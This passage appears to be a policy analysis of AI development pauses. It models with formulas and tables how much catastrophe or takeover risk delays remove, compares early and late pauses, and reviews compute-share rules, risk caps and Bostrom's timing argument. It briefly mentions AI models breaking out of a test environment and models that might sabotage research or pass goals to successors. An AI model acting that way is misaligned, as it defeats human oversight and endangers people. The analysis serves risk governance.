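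Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimated the risk under a much longer delay in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). He thinks AI systems are more likely than not to turn on humanity under current conditions. If governments carried out the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* plan, which delays superintelligence by ten years, he would still put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but considers the alternatives worse.

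Some critics of a pause expect far less from it. In an online debate, one critic said they would reject a five-year delay that lowered existential risk by only 0.001 percentage points, because it would postpone medical cures and economic growth. They would seriously consider a delay that lowered the risk by 10 points, but found a reduction that large implausible. Two others in the debate thought a five-year delay would lower the risk by about 10 points or more.

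| Judgement | Length of delay | Fall in risk | Average fall per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's example | About 1 year | 35 points | 2.9 points |
| Kokotajlo on the *AI 2040* plan | 10 years | At least 35 points | At least 0.3 points |
| Supporters in the online debate | 5 years | 10 points | 0.17 points |
| The critic's example of a delay to reject | 5 years | 0.001 points | 0.00002 points |

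Excluding the last row, which is a hypothetical case rather than an estimate, the rows differ by a factor of 17. They don't all describe the same outcome, since a "total catastrophe" might include disasters other than an AI takeover. Part of the gap also comes from averaging over different periods. If the first year of a delay removes the most risk, a ten-year average will understate that year's effect. By Carlsmith's standard, an ideal pause is worth continuing if it removes between 0.1 and 1 percentage point of risk a year, so the reduction in every row except the last would justify waiting.

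### From months to probability

To compare delays of different lengths, we need a rule for how risk falls as the months pass. Gan derives one for the takeoff period by treating the value of a month as the difference between what researchers learn and what the world risks in the meantime. He assumes for now that after a pause the developer follows exactly the path it would have followed anyway, at the same pace, so there is no catch-up. The calculation uses three quantities:

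- m is the rate at which a month of safety research lowers all later hazard.
- A is the cumulative hazard still ahead when the pause begins.
- w is the hazard per month of standing still, which comes from the models already in use.

A month of research removes a fraction m of the hazard A, and the month itself costs w. A short pause therefore lowers cumulative hazard by

mA − w

for each month it lasts, and raises it if w is larger than mA.

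In Gan's scenario, A is 1.386, the cumulative hazard that corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. He sets w at only 0.00235, or about a quarter of a percent a month, because the models in use at the start of the takeoff period are far weaker than those at the end. At full speed, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. The value of m is 0.086, which means that each month of research removes 8.3 percent of later hazard. At the start, a month of delay therefore saves

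0.086 × 1.386 − 0.00235 = 0.117

of cumulative hazard. The exposure term is tiny by comparison. The hazard still ahead is as large as the hazard of standing still for 590 months.

A long pause saves less than this for each month, because each month of research works on what earlier months have left. After T months, the hazard ahead has shrunk from A to A × e^(−mT). The hazard of the existing models has shrunk at the same rate, since the new knowledge protects them too, so the whole wait costs w × (1 − e^(−mT))/m. Putting the two together, the pause lowers cumulative hazard by

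[(1 − e^(−mT))/m] × (mA − w)

The term in square brackets is the length of the pause in effective months. A 12-month pause counts as 7.48 effective months, so it reduces cumulative hazard by 7.48 × 0.117, or about 0.875, from 1.386 to 0.511. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 40 percent.

| Length of pause | Cumulative hazard left | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.386 | 75% |
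| 1 month | 1.274 | 72% |
| 3 months | 1.077 | 66% |
| 6 months | 0.838 | 57% |
| 12 months | 0.511 | 40% |
| 24 months | 0.199 | 18% |
| 36 months | 0.089 | 8% |
| No limit | 0.027 | 2.7% |

The first month of delay removes 3 percentage points of catastrophe risk, the twelfth about 2.5 and the twenty-fourth about 1.3. Even an endless pause leaves a risk of 2.7 percent, because the existing models remain in use while researchers learn how to make them safe.

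The formula is hard to believe for very long pauses. It puts the risk after ten years at 2.7 percent, while Kokotajlo puts it at 15 percent. He told Rodriguez and Cox that human researchers working alone probably couldn't solve alignment in a decade. Some failures could stay hidden until it is too late to correct them, and he expects developers will have to stop several times and redo some training. He thinks a huge number of trustworthy AI researchers might solve alignment in a few years. So in his view, m starts low and might rise a lot once such researchers exist, while Gan's basic scenario keeps it constant.

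Gan also counts only the danger before the takeoff period ends. He assumes that AI still under human control at that point can help keep its successors under control. Anyone who expects danger after that would add it to A, which makes early research more valuable but also leaves more risk at the end.

### The 40 percent is an assumption

The 12-month result does not support the AI Futures Project's judgement that the risk could fall to 40 percent, because Gan chose m to produce that result. He took the 75 and 40 percent figures from the project's example, assumed that a 12-month pause caused the whole difference, and solved for the rate of learning that would explain it. The project had not described its regime as a 12-month pause, so treating it as one is a second assumption.

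The model is still useful for working out what a judgement about one pause implies for other pauses. The next table starts from different judgements about a 12-month pause and assumes in every case a 75 percent risk of catastrophe if development continues at full speed.

| Assumed risk after 12 months | Later hazard removed per month | Risk after 6 months | Risk after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
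| 40% | 8.3% | 57% | 18% |
| 60% | 3.6% | 68% | 46% |
| 70% | 1.3% | 73% | 65% |

The size of the benefit therefore depends almost entirely on the judgement used as input, though whether there is any benefit depends on it much less. With Gan's values for A and w, a month of delay lowers the total risk as long as research removes more than w/A of later hazard, which is about 0.17 percent, or a fiftieth of his fitted rate. This threshold is low only because he assumes that the models in use at the start pose little danger. If they were ten times as dangerous, the threshold would be 1.7 percent, and a person who believed the last row of the table should oppose the pause.

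### Other starting risks

Many people would put the risk well below 75 percent. Gan notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25 percent chance in 2022 of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and he cites surveys of AI researchers with median answers of 5 to 10 percent. He reruns his scenario with starting risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, still assuming that a pause removes the same share of the hazard.

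In the original scenario, a 12-month pause removes 63 percent of the cumulative hazard. Applying the same reduction to another starting risk, P, means converting P to cumulative hazard with H = −ln(1 − P), removing 63 percent and converting back. For a starting risk of 25 percent, H is 0.288. The pause lowers it to 0.106, which corresponds to a risk of about 10 percent.

| Risk without a pause | Risk after a 12-month pause | Average fall per month |
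|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 1.4 points |
| 75% | 40% | 2.9 points |
| 50% | 23% | 2.3 points |
| 25% | 10% | 1.2 points |
| 10% | 4% | 0.5 points |
| 5% | 2% | 0.3 points |

Risk falls by the most percentage points when it starts at about 80 percent. Someone who starts at 99 percent gains less from the same research, because the hazard is so large that the remaining 37 percent of it is still very likely to cause a catastrophe. People with low estimates have less risk to remove, but even at 5 percent, a year's pause removes about 3 points, far more than Carlsmith requires.

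The weak point is the assumption that research removes the same share of the hazard whatever the starting risk. One person might put the risk at 5 percent because they expect companies to fix nearly all alignment problems without a pause. The remaining danger might then come mostly from failures that nobody would discover in an extra year, and the pause would remove much less than 63 percent of it. Another person might give the same estimate because they think alignment is easy but hurried companies will make careless mistakes. A year could then remove most of the danger. Two people with the same starting estimate can therefore reasonably disagree about the value of a month.

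### If safety research achieves nothing

If researchers learn nothing useful during the pause, m is zero, and in the formula the pause only adds risk. A 12-month pause adds 12 × 0.00235, or 0.028, to the cumulative hazard, which raises the risk from 75 percent to about 76 percent.

This holds only if the developer resumes at its old pace. In Gan's scenario, the developer has four times as much compute when the pause ends, so at first it advances twice as fast as it would have at the same level of capability without the pause. The speedup then shrinks, because the developer would also have gained chips over time if it had never paused. By the end of the takeoff period, it advances about 1.35 times as fast.

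The company therefore spends about a quarter less time with the most capable models, which are by far the most dangerous in Gan's scenario. This removes 0.201 of cumulative hazard, while the pause added 0.028. On net, H falls by 0.173 and the risk falls by 4.7 percentage points, to about 70 percent, even though nobody has learned anything.

The pause helps here only because of such fast progress, which critics of a pause usually treat as a danger. In Gan's accounting, faster progress reduces state risk and leaves step risk unchanged. It can do harm only by leaving less time to learn, so it does none in this case, where there is nothing to learn.

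The result also depends on later models being much more dangerous than early ones. If every model were equally dangerous per month, the pause would raise the risk to about 80 percent. When Gan slows the takeoff, doubling its length to 36 months, the pause lowers the risk by 2.3 percentage points instead of 4.7.

A steady slowdown does worse than a pause if research achieves nothing. Gan considers a rule that limits capability research to 7.7 percent of a company's compute, instead of the usual 50, which ends the takeoff period a year late. The company then spends longer at every level, including the most dangerous ones, and the risk rises from 75 to about 80 percent. Another rule allows companies to use only older models for AI research. The AI Futures Project suggested a lag of nine months, but Gan needs a lag of 21 months to produce a year's delay. This rule slows progress most near the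 end, when the newest models are far ahead of the older ones, and raises the risk to 92 percent.

If research is as productive as Gan's fit implies, his version of the steady slowdown, which also gives safety research 25 percent of compute, lowers the risk to about 16 percent. The rule about older models, which adds no safety compute, lowers it only to 68 percent. The amount of risk that a year of delay removes therefore varies, even within one model.

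### What if speed itself is dangerous?

Gan notes that his result for a pause without learning could fail if hazard rises more than in proportion to speed. That is plausible, because a company that advances twice as fast has half as long to test each model and notice problems. Several untested changes might also interact in ways that people would have noticed if the changes had come one at a time.

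Suppose one advance in capability normally takes two months. The models in use carry a hazard of 0.02 a month, and the advance itself carries a hazard of 0.04, so the total is 0.08. If the company moves twice as fast, the advance takes one month, and the hazard from the models in use falls from 0.04 to 0.02. If the danger of the advance depends only on its size, it stays at 0.04 and the total falls to 0.06. But if the monthly danger from advancing rises with the square of speed, it is four times as high for half as long, so the hazard of the advance rises to 0.08 and the total to 0.10.

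Applying the square rule to the step risk in Gan's scenario reverses the result in a similar way. Catch-up still removes 0.201 of state risk, but it now adds 0.287 of step risk. Waiting adds another 0.028, so cumulative hazard rises by 0.114, and a pause in which nobody learns anything raises the risk from 75 to about 78 percent. If the monthly danger rose with the cube of speed, the risk would be about 85 percent. At an exponent of about 1.6, the pause would leave the total risk unchanged. Nobody knows the true exponent, and it could differ between training a model and letting AI systems run experiments by themselves.

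Catch-up has another drawback when safety research is productive. Gan's fitted example stops compute growth during the pause, so every later model arrives a full year late. If compute keeps growing and the company uses all of it, the final model arrives only about five months late, which gives researchers about five extra months, instead of twelve, to prepare for the most dangerous stage. The next table applies Gan's assumptions to a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, during which safety research keeps its usual 5 percent of compute.

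| After the pause | Research achieves nothing | Research removes 8.3% of later hazard a month |
|---|---|---|
| No catch-up | 76% | 40% |
| Catch-up, with step risk independent of speed | 70% | 52% |
| Catch-up, with monthly step risk rising with the square of speed | 78% | 59% |

Catch-up lowers the risk by about 6 points if safety research achieves nothing, but raises it by 12 points if the research is productive, even if speed itself isn't dangerous. People who expect the most from safety research therefore have the most reason to worry about accumulated chips. Catch-up also raises the risk in Gan's own simulations. When a company moves its capability researchers' compute to safety during the pause, the risk falls to 15 percent without catch-up and 20 percent with it.

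The overhang worry is therefore partly right, because catch-up can waste a large part of a pause. But on these assumptions it does not make a productive pause harmful. Even under the square rule, the risk falls from 75 to 59 percent. The pause would do harm under that rule only if research removed less than about 1.3 percent of later hazard a month. That is well below Gan's fitted rate, but nobody can rule it out, since the fitted rate is only a judgement expressed as a number. An exponent well above two, or the much larger overhang that a long pause could create, would raise the threshold.

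### How much of this needs a delay?

A pause changes how much time researchers have. It can also change how much compute they get, because a company that stops capability research has to do something else with its chips. The table compares three uses of those chips during a 12-month pause, assuming no catch-up afterwards.

| Use of the company's compute during the pause | Speed of safety learning | Risk after the pause |
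|---|---|---|
| All of it serves customers | Half the usual speed | 57% |
| Safety research keeps its usual 5% share | Usual speed | 40% |
| Capability research's share also goes to safety | 2.16 times the usual speed | 15% |

Every row has the same number of months of delay, but the fall in risk ranges from 18 to 60 points. Risk falls least per month in a pause where companies only serve customers, the simplest kind the AI Futures Project proposes. Gan assumes that half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated compute, so some learning continues even in this pause. Companies learn partly by watching how their models behave in use.

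The figures for the last row depend heavily on whether the knowledge lasts. If half of it were no longer useful by the end of the takeoff period, the risk after a pause with catch-up would be 33 percent instead of 20.

Companies could also do more safety research without pausing. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), calculates what happens when a company takes the extra compute from serving customers and leaves capability research alone, so every new model still arrives on its original date. In the main example, customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months of average service. If the company does most of the extra safety research early, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. If the risk starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent.

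By the conversion formula, a pause with the usual level of safety research would need to last about eight months to achieve the same reduction. The transfer has a big advantage over such a pause because it gives the leading company's rivals no time to catch up. It would still cost the company revenue, so a company acting alone might lose customers and investors to less careful competitors.

With the same total loss to customers, allowing a slowdown in capability research as well as the transfer lowers the risk by less than one further percentage point under the best rule that Gan tested. But this comparison limits the loss to only two months' worth of services, which leaves little room for a long delay. A slowdown counts toward that limit because customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will no longer need when the takeoff period is over.

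The best source of compute for safety work also depends on how a company divides its chips now. In Gan's main example, capability research gets 50 percent of compute and customers get 45 percent. When research's share is above about 64 percent, customers lose less if the company takes the next unit of safety compute from capability research, even though this delays new models. Gan cites Anthropic's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than paying customers. On those figures, slowing research somewhat would reduce risk with less loss to customers than taking compute from them directly.

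Compute is a limited substitute for time in both papers. Doubling safety research's share of a company's compute from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth, and giving it all of the company's compute would make learning 2.74 times as fast. These figures are also assumptions, and they may be too optimistic if most alignment research has to happen in sequence.

A pause also removes a lot of risk when a company has already moved compute from customers to safety. Suppose that move has lowered the risk to 51 percent, and the company then pauses for 12 months at the start of the takeoff period, with no catch-up and with learning at the usual speed during the pause. By the formula, the risk falls to about 24 percent, a drop of 27 percentage points, compared with 35 for a company that had not increased its safety research.

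## Is a month of delay worth more early or late?

A country that pauses alone can do so for only about as long as its lead lasts, so it has to choose when to pause. The AI Futures Project wants most of the delay to come late in the takeoff period, which starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering (the Automated Coder) and ends with one that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. In Gan's main scenario, however, a month of delay is worth most at the very start of that period and does harm near the end.

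### Why the last months look most valuable

The AI Futures Project gives two reasons for slowing down late. Going too fast is most dangerous when AI is most capable, and by then AI systems could do much of the work on alignment and governance, so more would get done in each extra month. The project criticises rules that limit capability research to a fixed share of compute because most of the delay they create comes while AI is still relatively weak.

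Gan also puts most of the danger in the last few months, but he subtracts the hazard of waiting from the hazard that research removes. The table shows the difference at several dates, with safety research at its usual 5 percent of compute.

| Month in which the pause starts | Hazard still ahead | Removed by a month of research | Added by a month of waiting | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
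| 6 | 1.34 | 0.116 | 0.005 | 0.111 |
| 12 | 1.23 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 1.05 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 16 | 0.91 | 0.079 | 0.088 | −0.009 |
| 17 | 0.66 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The saving from a month's pause falls by only a quarter over the first year, then drops sharply and turns negative at month 15.9 of 18. If the company moves its capability researchers' compute to safety during the pause, a month's pause at the start saves 0.255, and pausing remains worthwhile until month 16.7. If all compute is used to serve customers, pausing does harm from month 14.8.

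Research can't reduce danger that has already passed, and a company that stops late holds a much more dangerous model while it waits. A month of waiting at month 17 adds nearly 80 times as much hazard as a month at the start. Because the danger is concentrated at the end, there is reason to have done the research by then, but only a weak reason to wait before starting it.

Waiting would carry less risk if the company could withdraw its strongest model from use and study it safely. With perfect containment, a 12-month pause from month 15 would lower the total risk from 75 to 51 percent, compared with 67 percent if the model stayed in use. A pause at the start would lower it further, to 39 percent, because what researchers learn would make more of the later development safer.

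### When does it pay to wait?

The calculation so far assumes that researchers learn equally fast throughout and that early findings still apply to the final models. Gan relaxes both assumptions. He compares 12-month pauses in which compute moves from capability research to safety research and developers later resume at their old pace.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
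|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting makes a noticeable difference only in the last row, where research improves and early findings also go out of date. Month 9.2 is halfway through the takeoff period, but AI has covered only about 18 percent of the way from the Automated Coder to the final model, because progress is slow at first. Safety research is then about 22 percent more productive than at the start, and 57 percent of what researchers learn will still apply to the final model, up from 50 percent at the start. Together, these give the final model about 39 percent more protection.

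Even so, perfect timing lowers the remaining risk only from 30 to 27 percent. If the pause starts at once, losing half the early knowledge raises the risk by about 15 percentage points, roughly five times the effect of choosing the wrong date. For a government that can pause for a year, whether research on one model applies to the next matters more than exactly when the pause begins.

Growing compute is a better argument for waiting to pause. If development can catch up afterwards, a 12-month pause starting in month 12 delays the final model by about nine months, compared with five for a pause at the start, because less development remains in which to catch up. The next table returns to Gan's original assumptions that knowledge lasts, productivity is constant and safety gets the usual 5 percent of compute. It also assumes that faster progress does not make each step more dangerous.

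| Start of a 12-month pause | Total risk without catch-up | Total risk with catch-up |
|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 40% | 52% |
| Month 6 | 43% | 48% |
| Month 9 | 46% | 47% |
| Month 12 | 52% | 50% |
| Month 15 | 67% | 64% |

With catch-up, a pause that starts in month 9 leaves about five points less risk than one that starts immediately. But in both columns, the risk rises steeply after month 12.

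A cap on monthly risk, which the AI Futures Project favours, can force a pause to start later than is best for reducing total risk. Gan tests a cap on hazard of 0.15 a month, or about a 14 percent monthly chance of catastrophe, assuming research productivity triples and half of early knowledge fades. Only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 keep every month under the cap. An earlier pause leaves the final models too poorly protected, and after month 15.8 the developer has already broken the cap. The best permitted pause cuts total risk by 43.2 points. An immediate pause cuts it slightly more but breaks the cap later.

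The two views are closer than they appear, because Gan's month 0 is the arrival of the Automated Coder. That is roughly when the AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin. Some of its members think starting today would be clearly good in expectation, while others think it would be neutral or only weakly good. The project points out that starting earlier postpones the Automated Coder more than it lengthens the takeoff period.

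On Gan's numbers, there is little reason to start sooner either. Waiting adds almost no hazard at month 0, so a month of delay before then could save at most about 0.119 instead of 0.117, even if research were equally productive. That advantage would disappear if a few percent of the early knowledge went out of date before the Automated Coder arrived.

### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks which launch date would be best for people alive today. He leaves out future generations and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

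His simplest calculation compares launching immediately with never launching. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. A launch with a probability x of killing everyone would then raise life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life to only 60 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

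#### How long should people wait?

The choice changes when people can wait for safer AI. Bostrom assumes that research lowers the risk of a failed launch by a fixed fraction each year, while people continue to die of other causes. The launch date that maximises life expectancy is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the result is negative, an immediate launch is best. The table gives some of the waits that Bostrom calculates.

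| Yearly fall in risk | Risk starts at 5% | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits usually make sense when research helps at a moderate pace, because waiting is pointless if research barely helps, and a short wait is enough if it works very quickly.

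Bostrom's paper supports a long delay if one accepts Gan's numbers, though critics read it as a case for haste. If the starting risk is 75 percent and research removes 8.3 percent of it each month, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about 3.4 years. Even with a starting risk of 10 percent, the wait is about 17 months. These figures are rough because Gan's rate applies to hazard and Bostrom's to probability. Still, counting the people who die while waiting does not rule out a one-year pause unless safety research is much less productive than Gan assumes.

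For a delay of a year or two, Bostrom's formula also gives about three times too many of those deaths. It uses a 2.5 percent yearly chance of dying, to match an average of 40 remaining years. But 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, less than 1 percent of the world's population, because most people alive are still far from old age.

#### The "safety windfall"

Bostrom then drops the assumption that research progresses steadily. Until AGI exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors, but after that they can test the actual system and use it to help with the research. He therefore expects a burst of progress at that point, which he calls a safety windfall. In his main scenarios, risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, which removes about 30 percent of it. Another year of research removes 25 percent of what is left. The rate then drops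 to 5 or 10 percent a year for five years, and to 2 percent after that.

A short pause after AGI arrives is worth a lot. Suppose AGI is five years away and research until then lowers the risk by 5 percent a year. By Bostrom's calculations, the best pause lasts about nine months if the risk starts at 20 percent, 1.3 years if it starts at 50 percent, and 2.2 years if it starts at 80 percent.

A month at the start of the windfall removes about 9.5 percent of the risk, close to the 8.3 percent that Gan assumes throughout the takeoff period. But before AGI, a month in this scenario removes only about 0.4 percent. Late research is therefore more than 20 times as productive as early research, whereas Gan assumes that productivity only triples. Much of the disagreement about early and late pauses is over the size of this ratio, which nobody has measured.

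Bostrom also assumes that AGI is not yet in general use during the pause, which removes most of the danger that makes late pauses harmful in Gan's model. That may be too optimistic, because keeping a model from the public doesn't make it harmless. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were in a test environment at the time. Bostrom accepts that near-AGI systems could make the world more dangerous, and he recommends shorter pauses if they do.

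He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If AGI is five years away, the risk starts at 20 percent and early research lowers it by 10 percent a year, the best plan in his model is to build AGI immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. The advice to hurry depends on counting the people who die before AGI arrives. Early research still lowers the risk in this model, though more slowly than later research, so someone who cared only about preventing an AI catastrophe would have no reason to skip it.

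#### Objections to the paper

The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about. Bostrom answered similar complaints on LessWrong by saying that he does not endorse this viewpoint as the whole of ethics and was examining one part of a complicated question. Some readers thought the viewpoint made his conclusion almost automatic, because a large gamble is bound to look attractive if only the lifespans of living people count and only AI can extend them much.

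Jan Kulveit, one of those readers, added that life expectancy leaves out much of what people want, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Haggstrom doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He thinks developers should get the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent.

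Readers also objected that some outcomes are worse than extinction. If a few powerful people controlled superintelligence, they might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Counting such outcomes would lower the level of risk people should accept.

Another objection is that medicine might extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom finds that if death rates fell to the level of a healthy 20-year-old by the time AGI arrived, the best pause in the scenario with a 50 percent starting risk would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years. He gives no probability for such a breakthrough, though it would greatly change his advice. Bostrom replied that weaker AI might speed up longevity medicine, which he considers another reason to hold any pause "as late as possible".

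These objections seriously weaken the case for hurrying towards AGI, but they do not affect the argument for a late pause. Researchers may learn more from a finished system than from its predecessors, whatever one thinks about future generations.

Bostrom also lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. If a pause came too early, people might decide it was pointless and refuse a later one. An exemption for national security could move AI work into the military, and a system strict enough to enforce the pause could make governments more totalitarian. Campaigning could turn AI into a polarised issue or lead companies to close ranks and sideline their safety researchers. A pause could also be extended indefinitely by people who always prefer to wait a little longer. Several items, such as secret work by countries that break an agreement, describe a pause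 that fails to stop development. Bostrom attaches no probabilities to any of these outcomes, so the list doesn't show that a pause is likely to do more harm than good.

### A lead can be spent only once

Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its own lead by pausing, partly because no regulator has to enforce the pause. But he noted that it was unclear who was ahead, and that any lead was only a few months.

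The United States may have a longer lead, about a year over China, but using six months of it today would leave only six for the takeoff period. On Gan's original assumptions, if nothing learned today still applied by then, using half of the lead now would leave the risk at 57 percent instead of 40. If everything learned today still applied and research were as productive now as during takeoff, using half now would add almost no risk.

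The AI Futures Project points out that if companies can't protect their models, it may be better to delay while those models are still relatively weak, because competitors then have less to steal or copy. A late pause would leave a much more capable model exposed to spies for months.

Small trials, such as Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining, use up very little of the lead, so a government could practise slowing companies down this way and keep nearly all of it for later.

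### The right moment may pass

A plan to pause later might never be carried out. The AI Futures Project warns that the government could change its mind, or that even more dangerous systems could exist by the time people agree that the Automated Coder has arrived. It defines this milestone as the point at which companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. No company will ever face that choice, so there may be no obvious event to act on. Evaluators can also be slow. METR did not decide until November whether Anthropic's July models had crossed an early warning threshold.

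*AI pause the case for ASAP*, a post on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, argues that once people are confident that current models are dangerous, it is already very late to start a pause. It adds that a successful pause now would make later ones more likely, because the public would see that institutions can control a technology and governments would have practice before a pause mattered most. Bostrom fears that an early pause would look pointless and that an ignored warning would discredit those who gave it. Events since 2023 count somewhat against the second fear. The leading labs ignored the 2023 letter and no catastrophe followed, but support for slowing down is now much stronger inside those companies. A pause that seemed to achieve nothing might still do more damage to the cause than an ignored letter.

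A government that delays a pause can add more risk by acting too late than it removes by acting at the right time. In the case with catch-up, waiting until month 9 can lower the risk to 47 percent, compared with 52 percent for an immediate pause, but acting six months late, at month 15, raises it to 64 percent. Waiting is a bad bet once the chance of being that late is somewhat over a quarter. If missing the moment means that no pause happens, the threshold falls to about one in six. In the example where Gan found the largest benefit from waiting, with tripled productivity and half of early knowledge lost, the threshold is only about 6 percent.

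A government could also split its lead between two pauses. Assuming no catch-up and research that stays useful, a six-month pause at the Automated Coder followed by another from month 9 would lower the risk to about 42 percent, only two points worse than using the whole year at the start. Researchers could then study two generations of models. If the second pause never happened, the first would still have lowered the risk from 75 to 57 percent.

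## How could a pause end without a surge?

Progress can surge after a pause only if developers have built up chips or methods they were not using for frontier models and may then use them all at once. A government can limit the build-up or let developers use it only gradually. It can also arrange to have the extra chips destroyed if an agreement fails. Some of these arrangements would make it hard to end a pause at all.

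### Four options for the United States

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed four ways to slow American AI companies. It would start with the simplest and move towards rules that work better but need more preparation. The numbers in the table are the project's examples.

| Option | What the government requires | What builds up | What happens when the rule ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference-only pause | All compute serves outside customers | Chips, and cheaper ways to run models | Research goes from no compute to whatever share the company chooses |
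| Minimum shares | At least 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for published safety research | Chips, though capability research keeps about 5 percent of them | The research share can rise in steps or jump in a day |
| Lag on research models | AI research uses only models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Newer models that companies may sell but not use for research | Researchers get nine months of better AI assistants at once |
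| Risk cap | Each company stays below 1 percent existential risk a month | Whatever assessors judge too dangerous to use | Companies advance as their assessed risk falls |

The project sees the inference-only pause as a stopgap until auditors are ready to supervise training. Compliance is easy to check because any chip that isn't serving customers must sit idle. But if a company's compute triples during a year's pause and half of it then goes to research, as it did before the pause, researchers will have three times as much compute. If quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, as Gan assumes, they would work about 1.7 times as fast.

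Minimum shares restrict capability research less, because 5 percent of a growing stock of compute is also a growing amount. If compute triples every year, capability research regains its original amount in about two years. Companies could cheat by having an outside firm use their models to generate training data and then buying that data. The project would therefore forbid them to buy AI-generated data or to train on customers' conversations.

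Ending this rule also needs planning. If a company's permitted share rose from 5 to 50 percent overnight, research would have ten times the compute and go about 3.2 times as fast. A government could instead double the share every six months, returning it to 50 percent in a little under two years. If total compute also doubled every six months, research speed would double every six months instead of rising by the usual 41 percent. That is still fast, but the government could stop raising the share at any step if something went wrong.

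Under the lag on research models, each new model becomes available to researchers nine months after its training ends, so the limit moves forward automatically. The public would have each model before the company used it for research. The lag would also delay when a model could sabotage AI research or pass its own goals to a successor. It slows progress most if AI is improving very quickly, so people who doubt there will be an intelligence explosion should expect it to slow progress only a little. But nine months is half of the 18-month takeoff in the project's example, so abolishing the lag in one day during such a takeoff could cause a large jump.

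A risk cap has no end date. A company may advance whenever it can convince independent assessors that doing so is safe enough, which gives it a reason to choose safer methods even if they need ten times the compute. The 1 percent cap is still extremely high. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Three companies that each ran a 1 percent risk every month for 18 months would together have about a 42 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

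The project considers a risk cap the best option if the government can run it well. A cap would depend on numerical estimates of risk, though, and METR's existing reports on AI companies contain none. Companies would press assessors for favourable judgements, and a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. Rules about compute shares are easier to apply equally.

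### Learning first, then repeating the original path

Gan describes a strategy he calls "learn-then-replay", which uses accumulated chips without letting development accelerate. The developer first stops capability research and devotes all of its compute to safety. It then follows the path it would have followed without the pause, at the original speed, using only as much research compute as that path requires.

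If research normally takes half of a company's compute and compute doubles every six months, the share it needs after waiting T months is

50% × 2^(−T/6)

After a year, the company has four times as many chips, so 12.5 percent of them can do the work that half did before. In the strict version of the design, the other 87.5 percent goes to safety research until the end of the takeoff period, and every new level of capability arrives exactly 12 months late.

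The growing stock of chips, which critics of a pause see as the danger, makes this possible. With no growth in compute, the replay would need the full 50 percent, leaving much less for safety. If compute doubled every 12 months, the replay would need 25 percent.

#### When it works

Gan tests whether the design can both cap the monthly hazard and limit the delay to 12 months. His cap is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. The model in use at the start must already be under the cap, because the company has not yet learned anything that would make it safer. Research must then reduce the hazard quickly enough to keep every later model under the cap.

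The final model is the hardest case. Without any safety knowledge, the hazard of merely operating it would be about 57 times the cap, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. At Gan's fitted rate of learning, with all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the task takes 17.2 months. Takeoff and the permitted delay together last 30 months, so research could be a little less productive than Gan assumes. But if a month of research at the usual 5 percent of compute removes less than about 4.8 percent of later hazard, no rule can both keep hazard under the cap and stay within the permitted delay.

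That limit is generous because it leaves no compute for development. The next table shows what three versions of the design need and what customers lose.

| Version | Compute during the replay | Later hazard that research must remove per month | Five-year services lost | Risk of catastrophe at Gan's fitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, after 12 months of learning | 12.5% research, 87.5% safety | 5.8% | 13% | 2% |
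| Usual safety share, after 12 months of learning | 12.5% research, 5% safety, 82.5% customers | 8.9% | 4.7% | 9% |
| Cheapest at the fitted rate, after 7.5 months of learning | 21% research, 40% safety, 39% customers | 8.3% | 4.1% | 8% |

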